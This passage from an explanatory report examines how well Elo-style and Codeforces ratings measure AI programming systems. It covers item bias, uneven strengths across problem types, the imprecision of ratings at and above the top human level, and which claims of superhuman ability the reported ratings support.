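| 3000–3500 | 24 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3 |

One rating fits the ten-program results well but the single-program results badly. A single program failed on 39% of the problems rated 1700 to 2000, where the formula predicts 16%, but solved four times as many problems rated 2500 to 2900 as predicted.

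The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result, counted as 1 or 0. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, a Stanford contest in forecasting which questions AI systems answer correctly, uses the same measure. A constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25. If the Elo formula were right, the predictions for one program would score about 0.06, but they score 0.16. For ten programs, they score 0.08 where the formula implies 0.06, a difference that chance could explain.

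The extra programs hide the unevenness. In Good Bye 2023, problem E had 6 correct programs and problem H1 had 1,059, but both count as solved. Contest conditions probably also explain part of the single-program mismatch, since people can resubmit after a careless mistake on an easy problem and often run out of time before reaching the hard ones.

### Item bias

Test designers call an item, meaning a single question or problem, biased if members of two groups with equal overall skill have different chances of getting it right. This is known as differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of skill.

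The usual framework for detecting this is item response theory, which estimates people's skills and the items' difficulties from the same set of answers. Its simplest version has one parameter per item. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, write it as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

where s is the person's skill and d is the item's difficulty. For a competitor rated R and a problem rated D, setting s = R ln(10)/400 and d = D ln(10)/400 turns this into the Elo formula with the problem as the opponent, which Zheng and colleagues use in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. One unit of skill is about 174 rating points.

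Bias adds a term to the difficulty. If a problem is harder for machines than for people by δ points, a machine's chance is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D + δ − R)/400))

If δ were the same for every problem, the machine's rating would be δ points lower, and no results could distinguish this from lower skill. Researchers can therefore detect bias only by comparing problems. For single programs by o3, the nine problems rated 2300 have effective difficulties from about 1600 to about 3060.

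Item bias is a claim about groups, though, and o3 is only one system. Other systems might find different problems hard. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tested for such differences on a safety benchmark and found that OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall score differed on 13 items. The number of biased items also depended on how the study measured the overall ability it used to match models. AI models don't necessarily form a single group, so a problem's δ for "machines" may be an average of quite different values.

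A single rating can hide a system's strengths and weaknesses, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of a contest's problems need a data structure and the other half need one clever observation, and each half has problems rated 1600, 2000 and 2400. System X performs at 2400 on data structures and 1600 on observations, while system Y does the reverse.

| Competitor | Data structures | Observations | Expected solved out of 6 | Overall rating | Rating if two thirds of problems need data structures |
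|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2000 | 2000 | 3.0 | 2000 | 2000 |
| System X | 2400 | 1600 | 3.0 | 2000 | 2126 |
| System Y | 1600 | 2400 | 3.0 | 2000 | 1874 |

All three are rated 2000 on the balanced contest. With a different mix, X and Y are 252 points apart, although neither has changed.

### Ratings by problem type in 2025

Zheng and colleagues looked for profiles like these in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, where olympiad medallists labelled 584 problems by type. They sorted the types into three groups. Knowledge-heavy problems are much easier for someone who already knows the technique or has a code template. Logic-heavy problems need a long but systematic derivation. Observation-heavy problems depend on a single insight, and the program is often short once the solver has it.

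In mid-2025, models did much better on the first two groups. The best model tested, o4-mini-high, reached grandmaster level only on combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees. Most models' ratings were below 1500 on game theory, greedy algorithms and other observation-heavy types. The models also struggled with problems that require working through many separate cases.

o4-mini-high's low rating on interactive problems came from only 21 of them. Its standard error is probably around 150 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole 600-point gap from the model's overall rating.

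o3-mini also made different errors from people with similar ratings. In the comparison of 125 of its failed submissions with 125 of theirs, it made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It reached a similar rating with better coding but worse algorithms.

Zheng and colleagues also found that people's performance was more consistent across problem types. An average over many people would be consistent whatever their strengths, because Codeforces calculates each problem's rating from human results. If people as a group are weak at geometry, geometry problems get higher ratings, and the weakness disappears from the comparison. The finding is therefore informative only about individuals, and someone who has practised little besides graph problems might have a profile as uneven as a model's.

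Extra attempts helped most where models were weak. When Zheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts from one to ten for o4-mini at its medium setting, game theory, greedy algorithms and case work were among the five problem types that improved most. They attribute this to guessing, since a model can often solve such problems by trying a plausible conclusion. This fits o3's results, where allowing ten submissions hid most of the unevenness seen with one.

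### Have the profiles evened out?

Later models have surpassed these scores. Every model in the original study failed all the problems rated above 3000. Pan and colleagues note that within months GPT-5-high solved 5.9% of the benchmark's hard problems. In 2026, OpenAI's system solved every problem in AtCoder's algorithm final. Vals AI reports that it no longer runs the older and easier LiveCodeBench on new models because scores have saturated, with the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, at 90.5% (*LiveCodeBench*, 2026). But a model that solves nearly every problem will look equally strong across problem types, even if its performance would vary by type on harder problems.

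*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent data on interactive problems, a former weak spot for AI systems. Gemini 3 Pro solved 55% of its 322 problems with a single program and GPT-5.2 solved 54%, compared with 31% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the hard problems, the two newer models solved 37% and 34%.

Differences between categories were modest. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate ranged from 47% on greedy problems to 61% on problems about bits. With five attempts, the range narrowed to between 71% and 77%. These are raw success rates, so some of the differences may be because some categories had harder problems.

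About a quarter of both newer models' failures were specific to interaction, such as breaking the communication rules or asking too many questions, which suggests a remaining weakness. But Li, Shen and colleagues don't rate people on the same problems, so their results can't show whether interactive problems are still harder for AI systems than for people with the same overall rating.

In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) tested models on seven problem types, with 45 Codeforces problems of each type and the same mix of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved between 60% and 69% of each type, and the older GPT-4o solved between 29% and 42%. These differences are too small to support Jha and Jha's view that GPT-4o's 29% on greedy problems is a critical weakness. With 45 problems per type, the rates have standard errors of about 6 percentage points,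 so the results for seven equally hard types would typically differ by about 16 points from best to worst, which is more than either model's results did.

This isn't good evidence of an even profile either. The problems predate both models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen them in training. Jha and Jha ran each program on at most three public tests, so wrong programs could pass. They also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

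Few studies compare AI systems with people on the same problems. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) found GPT-5.5 ahead of human contestants on only one of three olympiad tasks. But the model made a single submission without feedback, while people had five hours and up to 50 submissions per task. Three tasks also provide little evidence about the model's pattern of strengths, since even with two equally strong people, the same one would rarely finish ahead on all three.

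The AtCoder final shows that even when a system is far ahead of the best people, the problems that are hard for it can differ from those that are hard for them. The available evidence suggests that newer models have fewer severe weaknesses, but it doesn't suggest that their strengths and weaknesses now match people's.

### People specialise too

Human competitors also have favourite topics, and their ratings are still useful. A rating only needs to predict how someone will do on a typical mix of problems. Over a whole contest, strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. On this view, an uneven AI system can be rated in the same way as a human specialist.

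A single rating can predict a model's results when the new problems resemble those in the test. Interactive problems make up about 4% of *LiveCodeBench Pro*, so a 600-point weakness on them lowers a model's overall rating by only about 25 points. That rating would still predict the model's results in ordinary rounds, but it would be about 600 points too high for a contest made up entirely of interactive problems.

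Scores on other tests also depend on how much weight each skill gets. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against evaluating AI with human tests, notes that MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A model that improves at law can therefore overtake one that is much better at chemistry. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on one scale using their average scores, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. On Codeforces, problem setters decide the weights by choosing the problems.

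Those choices may change in response to AI. Setters can run a draft problem through current models and keep it if the models fail, as Zheng and colleagues suspected some were already doing. Setters have no similar reason to choose problems that one particular person finds hard. A model's old rating could then overstate how well it would do in new rounds, even if its skills hadn't changed.

An uneven system's rating also depends on the number of contests, because the mix of problems varies between them. In the invented example, if each of the six problems is equally likely to be of either type, this variation alone would give system X's single-contest rating a standard deviation of roughly 150 points. Averaging 12 contests would reduce this to about 45. An uneven system can therefore have an accurate long-run rating that predicts individual contests poorly.

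The defence also requires the system to work as it did in the test, with the same number of programs and submissions. Even then, o3's rating doesn't justify assuming it has every skill a person with that rating would normally have.

### Fitting people and models together

Estimating bias properly requires results from many people and many AI systems on the same problems. The largest study of this kind covers quiz questions, not programming. Gor and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 responses from 155 people and about 70 AI systems. They replaced the single skill with several:

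P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−Σ r_k(s_k − d_k))

Here s_k is the competitor's skill of kind k, d_k is the question's difficulty for that kind of skill, and the weights r_k, which add up to 1, show how much each kind matters for the question. In the invented example, a data-structure problem would have weights of 1 and 0, and an observation problem would have weights of 0 and 1.

One study found five kinds of skill, and people and machines had clearly different profiles across them. People did better on questions with indirect clues that required an intuitive leap, while GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B did better at recalling specific facts. Both models are from 2024, so the particular strengths may have changed.

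The human profiles are also smoother than the raw data. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined many players into groups and usually took each group's majority answer, which averages out individual specialities. Each question reveals its clues one at a time, from hardest to easiest, and the study assumed that a player who answered correctly after one clue would also have been right after every later clue. The study therefore added some of the regularity that lets a single number describe people.

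More recent studies also put people and AI models on one scale. *AUDITA* (2026) does this with questions about audio recordings, treating each model or group of people as one test-taker. Its statistical model adds a second parameter for how sharply a question separates strong from weak test-takers. Takayama and Shimizu use the same two parameters for language models alone, and state that any such shared scale assumes each item works the same way in every group. Whether this holds for people and AI systems is the point in dispute.

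*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses a more informative design for school tests. It estimates each question's difficulty twice, once from models' answers and once from real students' results, and compares the two. Researchers could do the same on Codeforces, which already rates problems from human results, by running a few dozen different AI systems on the same recent rounds. If the two sets of difficulties agreed, a shared scale would be reasonable. If they disagreed mainly by problem type, a separate rating for each type would be more useful than an overall one.

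Such a study would need many distinct systems, because repeated answers from one model reduce noise but don't add test-takers. For example, o3's 1,162 programs per problem count as the work of one test-taker.

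## What can a rating say above the best humans?

Uneven strengths would matter less for a system that beat people at everything, but its rating would be hard to estimate. Elo-style ratings are calculated from a mixture of wins and losses, so scales built for people become imprecise near the top, where losses are rare. A competitor who always wins has no finite rating.

### How precision falls with the gap

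Suppose a competitor faces n opponents who all have the same rating, in independent comparisons, and has a chance p of winning each one. The share of wins has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by the slope of the Elo curve converts it into rating points. The slope is p(1 − p) ln(10)/400, so

SE = 173.7 / √(n p(1 − p))

where 173.7 is 400/ln(10). The standard error is smallest against equals and grows quickly as the gap widens:

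| Rating gap | Chance of winning | Standard error after n comparisons | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 50 | Expected losses among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 347/√n | 48 | 24 |
| 400 | 91% | 604/√n | 146 | 13 |
| 800 | 99% | 1,754/√n | 1,231 | 12 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 5,499/√n | about 12,100 | 12 |

When a system is far stronger than its opponents, the precision of its rating depends almost entirely on how many times it loses. About a dozen losses give a standard error of 50 points, whether they come from 1,200 comparisons or 12,000.

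This makes the rating sensitive to losses unrelated to skill. If a server fault makes a system lose 1% of its comparisons, its measured lead can't go much above 800 points, however strong it is. Such faults do happen. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) left GPT-5.2 out of its Codeforces comparison because of persistent connection timeouts.

The Elo curve may also have the wrong shape when the two sides are so unevenly matched. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested language models on puzzles from Lichess, which rates puzzles as if they were opponents. Under the Elo formula, a 200-point increase in a puzzle's rating should multiply a solver's odds of success by 0.32. For the models, the multiplier was 0.45 on puzzles of three to five moves and 0.72 on shorter ones.

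With the 0.45 figure, a model that solves half of the puzzles rated 2000 would solve 96% of those rated 1200 and 4% of those rated 2800. The Elo formula would give it a rating of about 1755 based on the easy puzzles and 2245 based on the hard ones. A system stronger than every available problem can be tested only on problems that are easy for it, so this error would make its rating too low.

### A competitor who always wins

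If a player wins every game, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the player's rating is infinite. If all the opponents have the same rating and the player beats each of them with probability p, the probability of n straight wins is p^n. This rises towards 1 as the player's assumed rating increases, so a higher rating always fits the record better.

The record still supports a lower bound. At the usual 95% confidence level, this is the lead at which n straight wins would happen 5% of the time:

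p = 0.05^(1/n), lead = 400 log₁₀(p/(1 − p))

For ten wins over equally rated opponents, p is 0.741 and the lead is at least about 183 points. The lower bound is 34 points for five wins, 607 for 100 wins and 1,009 for 1,000 wins. Once the record is long, ten times as many wins raise the bound by only about 400 points.

By these bounds, AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui showed a lead of at least 34 rating points. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee showed a lead of at least 607, while DeepMind's published ratings for the two programs were 1,446 points apart.

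A live Codeforces rating would stay finite, because MikeMirzayanov's formula takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, but it wouldn't settle. Suppose a competitor is so far ahead that its expected place is 1 + s, where s is small. After a win, the mean is √(1 + s), or about 1 + s/2. Halving s takes about 120 rating points, and a live rating moves only half that distance, so each win adds about 60 points, minus small deductions. The competitor's rating would therefore depend mostly on how many rounds it had entered.

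### Twelve rivals, one performance

The lower bound assumes independent comparisons, but when a system beats 12 rivals in one contest, all 12 results depend on a single performance.

One model of the whole contest that agrees with the Elo formula in every pairing makes each entrant's chance of coming first proportional to 10^(R/400), where R is the entrant's rating. Under this model, a system rated equal to its 12 rivals would win one contest in 13. Its chance of 12 independent wins over equals would be only one in 4,096.

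First place would support a lead of at least 219 points if it were counted as 12 separate wins. If it is counted as one contest, it can't rule out that the system is weaker than its rivals, because a system rated 80 points below all of them would still win about one contest in 20. Two first places would support a lead of at least about 215 points if both contests tested the same skill. OpenAI won both divisions of the 2026 World Tour Finals, but the heuristic and algorithm contests test somewhat different skills.

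### First place in a simulated contest

The *CodeElo* equation leaves out the 1 that Codeforces adds to an expected place, which turns the winner's infinite rating into a finite one.

With n people all rated 1500, the *CodeElo* equation for first place becomes

1 = n / (1 + 10^((r − 1500)/400)), so r = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(n − 1)

| People in the field, all rated 1500 | Winner's rating from the *CodeElo* equation | With the missing 1 restored | 95% lower bound from one first place |
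|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2298 | No finite rating | 1788 |
| 1,000 | 2700 | No finite rating | 2188 |
| 10,000 | 3100 | No finite rating | 2588 |

The last column uses the whole-contest model from the previous example. The finite ratings in the second column are what the equation gives for *second* place once the 1 is restored. They are about 510 points above the bounds in the last column, so they are neither best estimates nor cautious minimums.

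A winner's rating depends heavily on who else entered. If a system wins a round against 1,000 people rated 2200, the *CodeElo* equation gives it a rating of about 3400. If ten people rated 3500 also enter and the system still wins, its rating is about 3890. Beating the stronger field is better evidence of skill, but a system that would have beaten those ten people still gets about 3400 if they don't enter.

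Later papers have copied the equation. Wang and colleagues print it without the extra 1 in their Nemotron-Cascade study, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses a similar approach for 40 contests. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues also solve for the rating the way the earlier study did.

Li and colleagues corrected the equation in *Solvita* by using m − 1, which makes the rating for first place infinite again. Their program solves the equation by binary search over a range, and they give −500 to 5000 as an example. For a system in first place, the equation has no finite solution, so a search over that range would return the upper limit, 5000. Their protocol has no separate rule for this case.

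One such result could greatly change an average of 12 contests. If a system performs at 2800 in 11 of them and wins the other, its average is 2983 instead of 2800. A second win would raise it to 3167. Solvita's reported advantage over the same models without agents is roughly 150 to 300 points, about what one or two extra first places would add.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The running averages for Solvita's three underlying models stayed within 80 points of each other after the sixth round. If only one of them had taken first place in a round, its average would have moved about 170 points or more away from the others. So either none of them won a round, or they tended to win the same ones. Publishing each model's place in each contest would settle the matter.

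Fitting one rating to all the contests together, as OpenAI did for o3, largely avoids the problem. The estimate is then infinite only if the system wins every contest, though a finite estimate may still be very imprecise.

### When the prior supplies the answer

Problem-based ratings have the same difficulty when a model solves every problem, and they stay finite only with a prior like the one Zheng and colleagues use in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* used the same method in November 2026.

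For a model that solves every problem, the estimate is the rating r at which

(r − μ)/σ² = (ln(10)/400) Σ (1 − π_i)

where μ and σ are the prior's mean and standard deviation and π_i is the model's chance of solving problem i at rating r. The right side is the upward pull of the solved problems, which weakens as r rises. The left side is the prior's pull back towards μ. Suppose a model solves ten problems, all rated 3000:

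| Mean of the prior | Standard deviation 500 | Standard deviation 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 3334 | 3571 |
| 3100 | 3584 | 3771 |

The results are identical in all four cases, but the ratings differ by up to 437 points. The results alone show only that the rating is probably above 3183, by the same calculation as for ten straight wins.

Adding more problems does little to reduce the effect of the prior. If a model solves all of 100 problems rated 3000, the two priors with a standard deviation of 500 give ratings of 3722 and 3900. The gap is 178 points, down from 250 with fewer problems. The prior soon stops mattering when a model solves some problems and fails others, but when the model solves them all, only the prior keeps its rating from rising further.

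*OpenDeepThink* (2026), which tests a method for choosing among many candidate solutions, estimates a rating using a prior with mean 3100 and standard deviation 500. The mean is loosely based on the published rating of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the new estimate depends partly on an earlier simulated rating.

The prior has little effect on the rating if the model fails enough problems. Its share of the estimate is roughly SE²/(SE² + σ²), where SE is the standard error from the results alone and σ is the prior's standard deviation. With a standard error of 100 points, the prior's share is 4%, so moving its mean by 1,000 points would change the rating by about 40. With a standard error of 500 points, the prior's share is about half.

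*OpenDeepThink* also calculates a confidence interval by drawing new sets of problems at random from the original ones and re-estimating the rating for each set. This method is sensible when there are both successes and failures. If a model had solved every problem, every new set would also contain only successes, so the interval would be narrow even though the results would put no upper limit on the rating.

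### Perfect scores

Contest scores can hit a ceiling even without a rating formula. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes as a gold-medal performance. Gemini's score fell between those of human teams, but OpenAI's perfect score shows only that its system was at least good enough to solve those 12 problems.

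The submission counts are more informative than the score. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the system's first answer was right on 11 problems, but the hardest problem took nine submissions. GPT-5 produced the 11 correct answers, and an experimental model solved the hardest problem. The perfect score depended on this one problem that was difficult for the system. With three more problems like it, the result might have been 12 out of 15 or 15 out of 15.

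Both AI and people reached the maximum score on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports full marks for a model from the Chinese company RedNote. The best AI systems had scored 35 out of 42 the year before. AFP, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026), reported that Huawei had also announced a perfect score. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks too, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

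The result doesn't show whether either system is better than those seven people, or how much AI systems improved in a year. Antipov (2026) notes in *42 из 42 баллов. Нейросеть установила абсолютный рекорд на Международной математической олимпиаде* that RedNote's model is the smallest in its family. Even if the larger versions are much stronger, they couldn't have scored higher on the same exam.

Converting a tie like this into a rating would add false precision. The olympiad doesn't rate contestants, but suppose all 666 had the same rating. The *CodeElo* equation would put a system 1,129 points above them if it ranked first, and 766 points above them if it ranked eighth, behind the seven others with full marks. The 363-point difference would come entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

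### The highest ratings reported for AI

The ratings developers published for their models rose by about 750 points between early 2025 and September 2026. By April 2026, the model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed three models above 3000. Google's announcement *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports 3455 for the updated model. The highest rating, 3471, appears in a copy of a September 2026 DeepSeek model card hosted by DeepInfra, a company that runs AI models for customers.

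| Model | Codeforces rating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2724 | OpenAI, February 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3052 | DeepSeek, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3168 | DeepSeek, April 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3206 | DeepSeek, April 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3348 | DeepInfra's copy, September 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | Google, February 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3471 | DeepInfra's copy, September 2026 |

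DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears twice, with ratings 142 points apart. Its score on GPQA, a science test, also rose between the two cards, from 90.1% to 92.4%, so the later card may describe an updated version or different settings.

These ratings are all below Benq's 3792, the highest human rating on the May 2026 list. One snapshot of the list that gives Benq the same rating shows six people above 3500. Taken at face value, the ratings of Gemini 3 Deep Think and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would put both models in the top ten, but the DeepSeek model would finish ahead of Benq in only about one contest in seven.

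Few people have ratings this high, so a modest error changes the rank a lot. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a rating of 3206, based on 14 contests, and places it 23rd among human competitors. If results vary by 300 to 500 points per contest, as *CodeElo* found, the 95% interval for 14 contests is 160 to 270 points either way. For a rating of 3455, an error of 200 points either way could mean any rank from about second to about 20th. The 16-point gap between the two highest ratings in the table is too small to be meaningful.

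According to its evaluation document, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on 222 problems from Codeforces contests held between April and October 2025, with one attempt per problem. The company included only problems rated above 1500 by clist.by, a site that collects contests from many platforms. The document doesn't give the formula used to calculate the model's rating of 3455.

If Google DeepMind used the problem-based formula, most of those problems would have added little information about the rating. Someone rated 3455 would solve nearly every problem rated below 2500. If the problems were spread evenly between 1500 and 3500, the quarter rated above 3000, about 56 problems, would supply 88% of the information, and the standard error would be about 53 points. The error would be larger if the set had fewer very hard problems.

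The ratings of those hard problems are also uncertain because they depend on a handful of people. When nearly everybody in the field is rated far below a problem, its rating is about 120 points lower if two people solve it than if only one does. A problem that nobody solves has no finite rating. Codeforces caps problem ratings at 3500, so two problems with that rating could differ greatly in difficulty. A model rating near 3500 depends partly on these uncertain and capped problem ratings.

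The top human ratings are live ratings, which fluctuate by around 100 points, and whoever is first at a given moment has probably been a little lucky. Top competitors also win rounds, and rank inversion can't handle wins properly for anyone. Running the same procedure on Benq's contest history would show whether it returns something close to 3792. If it returned 3500, the procedure would be underrating the very best competitors, and the models' ratings might be too low for the same reason.

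The table doesn't set an upper limit for AI systems either, because the strongest ones may be missing from it. The September card has no Codeforces rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Minaiev compared GPT-5.6 to the model behind OpenAI's World Tour Finals win. Percentiles don't help at this level, since o3's rating of 2724 was already above 99.8% of competitors.

### Scores without a maximum

A test can separate competitors above the best person if higher scores are still possible. The International Olympiad in Informatics gives partial credit, and in 2026 Nvidia's system scored 535.4 out of 600 points, compared with 498.3 for the best human (Ficek and colleagues). Nearly two-thirds of the range above the best human score remained, so another system could still show that it was better.

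Optimisation contests, such as AtCoder's heuristic ones, have no known maximum score. If one program finds a shorter delivery route than every human entrant, another can find an even shorter one.

Many of these contests score each answer relative to the best one known. Suppose the score is the lowest known cost divided by the entrant's own cost. An answer that costs 110 scores 0.91 when the best costs 100. If somebody then finds one that costs 80, the same answer's score falls to 0.73. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which compares AI agents with people in AtCoder contests, notes that stored scores of this kind go out of date whenever a competitor improves. They can't be compared across time or between contestants.

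The study checks its reconstructed scores against the official standings. It accepts a contest only if the top ten finishers beat those placed 11th to 50th in at least 90% of pairings. One contest, AHC031, reached only 69% after the researchers rejudged 1,221 submissions. A few test cases with costs near zero dominated the total, so large differences on the other cases barely affected it. An open-ended score can therefore leave room above the best humans and still rank people poorly.

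A rating calculated from places can't distinguish between systems that beat every human, even when the task has a good open-ended score. If system A finds a route 5% shorter than the best person's and system B finds one 10% shorter, the score shows the difference, but each system places first against the people, so the rating treats them the same. If A and B play each other, their results give a rating gap, but that gap applies only within a pool of machines, as with chess engines.

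One way to keep comparing a system with people is to limit its time or computing power until it loses. *When Agents Slow Down* records each person's best score after one hour, two hours, four hours and so on. Researchers could use records like these to find how little time a system needs to match the best person's ten-day score. The result would be in hours or computing cost, not rating points, and it would keep changing as systems improved.

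Games with a lot of chance or hidden information can still produce a useful rating above the best people, because even a much better player loses regularly. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games on the public ladder of an online strategy game. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever. Under the Elo formula, this is a lead of 180 points, with a standard error of 25.

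The agent won 32 times and lost 18 times against shimatetsu, who shared the highest human rating on the ladder in that period. That record gives it a lead of 100 points with a standard error of 51, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 200. The two leads differ by 80 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The ladder ratings depend on K, a setting that determines how much each game moves a rating. When the study recalculated the ratings with K set to 20, they reflected about the last 20 games, and the agent ranked first by 137 points. With K set to 40, they reflected about the last 10 games, and the lead grew to 156 points. The wider lead is less certain, with a 25% chance that some other player is rated at least as high, compared with 6% when K is 20.

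## What do rating figures support in claims of superhuman ability?

The Generals.io agent won nearly three quarters of its 256 games against the player whom the community regards as the best ever, so calling it superhuman at that game is reasonable. A simulated Codeforces rating rarely supports such a strong statement. What it can support depends on which of at least five claims someone is making:

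| Claim about the system | Evidence it needs | Is a simulated rating enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than most registered users | A rating accurate to within a few hundred points | Yes |
| Among the top N competitors | A rating with an error bar, and a dated list of people's ratings | Only if the error bar is narrow compared with the gaps between ranks |
| Better than every person at one event | The standings of a live contest | No |
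| Reliably better than the best people under equal conditions | Many live contests against them, with the system and its resources fixed in advance | No |
| Better than people at the wider skill that the contest samples | Results on that wider work, with people doing the same tasks | No |

A system can meet the standard for one of these claims but not the others. ALE-Agent, for example, won a contest with 804 people when it ranked only 66th by rating.

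### Percentiles and populations

Developers often quote a percentile beside a rating. *CodeElo*, by Quan and colleagues, includes a table of Codeforces ratings, dated November 2024, in which the median user had a rating of 1073 and the 99th percentile was 2157. A model rated 1500 was therefore better than most users, even if its rating was 300 points too high.

The 99th percentile, a rating of 2157, is still far below the top. A February 2025 copy of the site's top ten, shown beside the thread *So it's official O3 mini reached +2k and O3 2700 ELO ratings*, lists tourist first at 3856. That is 1,699 points above the 99th percentile, which is only 1,084 points above the median. Under the Elo formula, someone rated 2157 would finish ahead of tourist in about one contest in 18,000.

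Percentiles also depend on who counts as a competitor. OpenAI gave its own set in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, and the two sets don't agree:

| Rating | Percentile in *CodeElo* | Percentile according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1073 | 50th | |
| 1258 | | 62nd |
| 1578 | 89th | |
| 1673 | | 89th |
| 2157 | 99th | |
| 2214 | | 98th |
| 2724 | | 99.8th |

A rating of 2214 has a lower percentile than a rating of 2157, probably because OpenAI counted a stronger group of people. It compared o3 with the site's leaderboard of active participants. A wider count of users includes many people who tried a contest or two and left. Newcomers' displayed ratings are also artificially low, so including them at those ratings raises everybody else's percentile.

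The same rating corresponds to a lower percentile in a stronger group. Suppose 200 people are rated above a system, and half of them enter a Division 1 round with 1,000 contestants. The system would be at about the 90th percentile of that round, even if it was at the 99.8th percentile of active participants.

These percentiles compare systems only with people who have contest ratings, and most programmers presumably have none because they have never entered a contest. Contestants are probably better than the average professional at algorithmic puzzles, so a system at the 99.8th percentile on Codeforces might rank even higher among all programmers on such puzzles. But that wouldn't make it a better software engineer than 99.8% of them.

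### o3 and the top 200

In early 2025, OpenAI claimed that o3 would rank among the top 200 active participants worldwide. That rank is consistent with the 99.8th percentile, which OpenAI also reported, if the leaderboard had about 100,000 people.

OpenAI based the claim on two comparisons. It compared o3's rating of 2724 with the leaderboard, and o3's share of solved problems with the shares solved by people who had entered at least eight of the 12 test contests. The second comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on assumed submission times. But it still favours o3, because nobody checked whether o3 would have finished within the contest time.

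The rank is also less precise than it sounds. If o3's rating of 2724 was close to 200th place, then the rank number multiplied by about twenty over the 707 points between heuristica, in tenth place, and o3. At that rate, an error of 200 points either way would put o3 between about 85th and about 470th. It would have been safer to claim that o3 ranked among the top few hundred when allowed this many attempts.

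The best human competitors were much further ahead of o3 than the phrase "top 200" suggests. OpenAI acknowledged in the same appendix that these competitors remained much stronger and solved more than 85% of the problems. o3 solved about 71%, leaving roughly twice as many unsolved. Yet the paper's conclusion says that more training and computing power had brought performance to "nearly match the best humans in the world". The ratings support the appendix, since someone rated 2724 would have finished ahead of tourist in only about one contest in 680.

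Later models have closed most of this gap in simulated ratings. Google reported 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 3471 for that model. Their places among people depend on the date of the list, as a later copy of the top ten from Codeforces shows:

| | February 2025 list | April 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Place of a system rated 3455 | 9th | 7th |
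| Place of a system rated 3471 | 7th | 6th |
| tourist's rating | 3856 | 3470 |
| Benq's rating | 3468 | 3792 |

The DeepSeek model's rating is 385 points below tourist's on the earlier list and one point above it on the later one. Anyone who says a system has matched a particular champion therefore needs to give a date.

Both models are still rated below the leader, so their ratings don't support a claim to beat everyone. The evidence for that claim comes from the live wins of 2026, and it applies to single events. Showing with 95% confidence that a system reliably finishes ahead of the best person, nine times in ten, would take 29 straight wins, and AtCoder holds its finals once a year. The large margins in 2026 add evidence beyond the number of wins, but they came from one final and one set of problems in each division.

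### What counts as equal conditions?

People disagree about whether an AI system's computing power should count in its favour. On one view, speed, parallel copies and the money spent on them are part of the system, just as a good memory is part of a person. Human contests don't equalise everything either, since some contestants have had years of coaching. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a coding agent in practice combines a model with the software and tools around it, and that changing any of these parts can move a score by as much as a new generation of model. A score therefore measures the whole combination.

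On the other view, a comparison of skill has to hold resources fixed, because otherwise one side can get a better result by using more of them. OpenAI accepted part of this argument when it used contestants' median scores to reduce o3's advantage from working in parallel.

Running parallel copies of a system and counting only the best result can add hundreds of points to its score without making any copy better at programming. Suppose a competitor's performance varies between contests with a standard deviation of 223 points, as the Elo formula implies. The best result from ten identical copies would be about 340 points above a single copy's average, and the best from 100 copies would be about 560 points above it. In practice, the gain is smaller when nobody can tell which copy did best before submitting, or when all the copies make the same mistakes.

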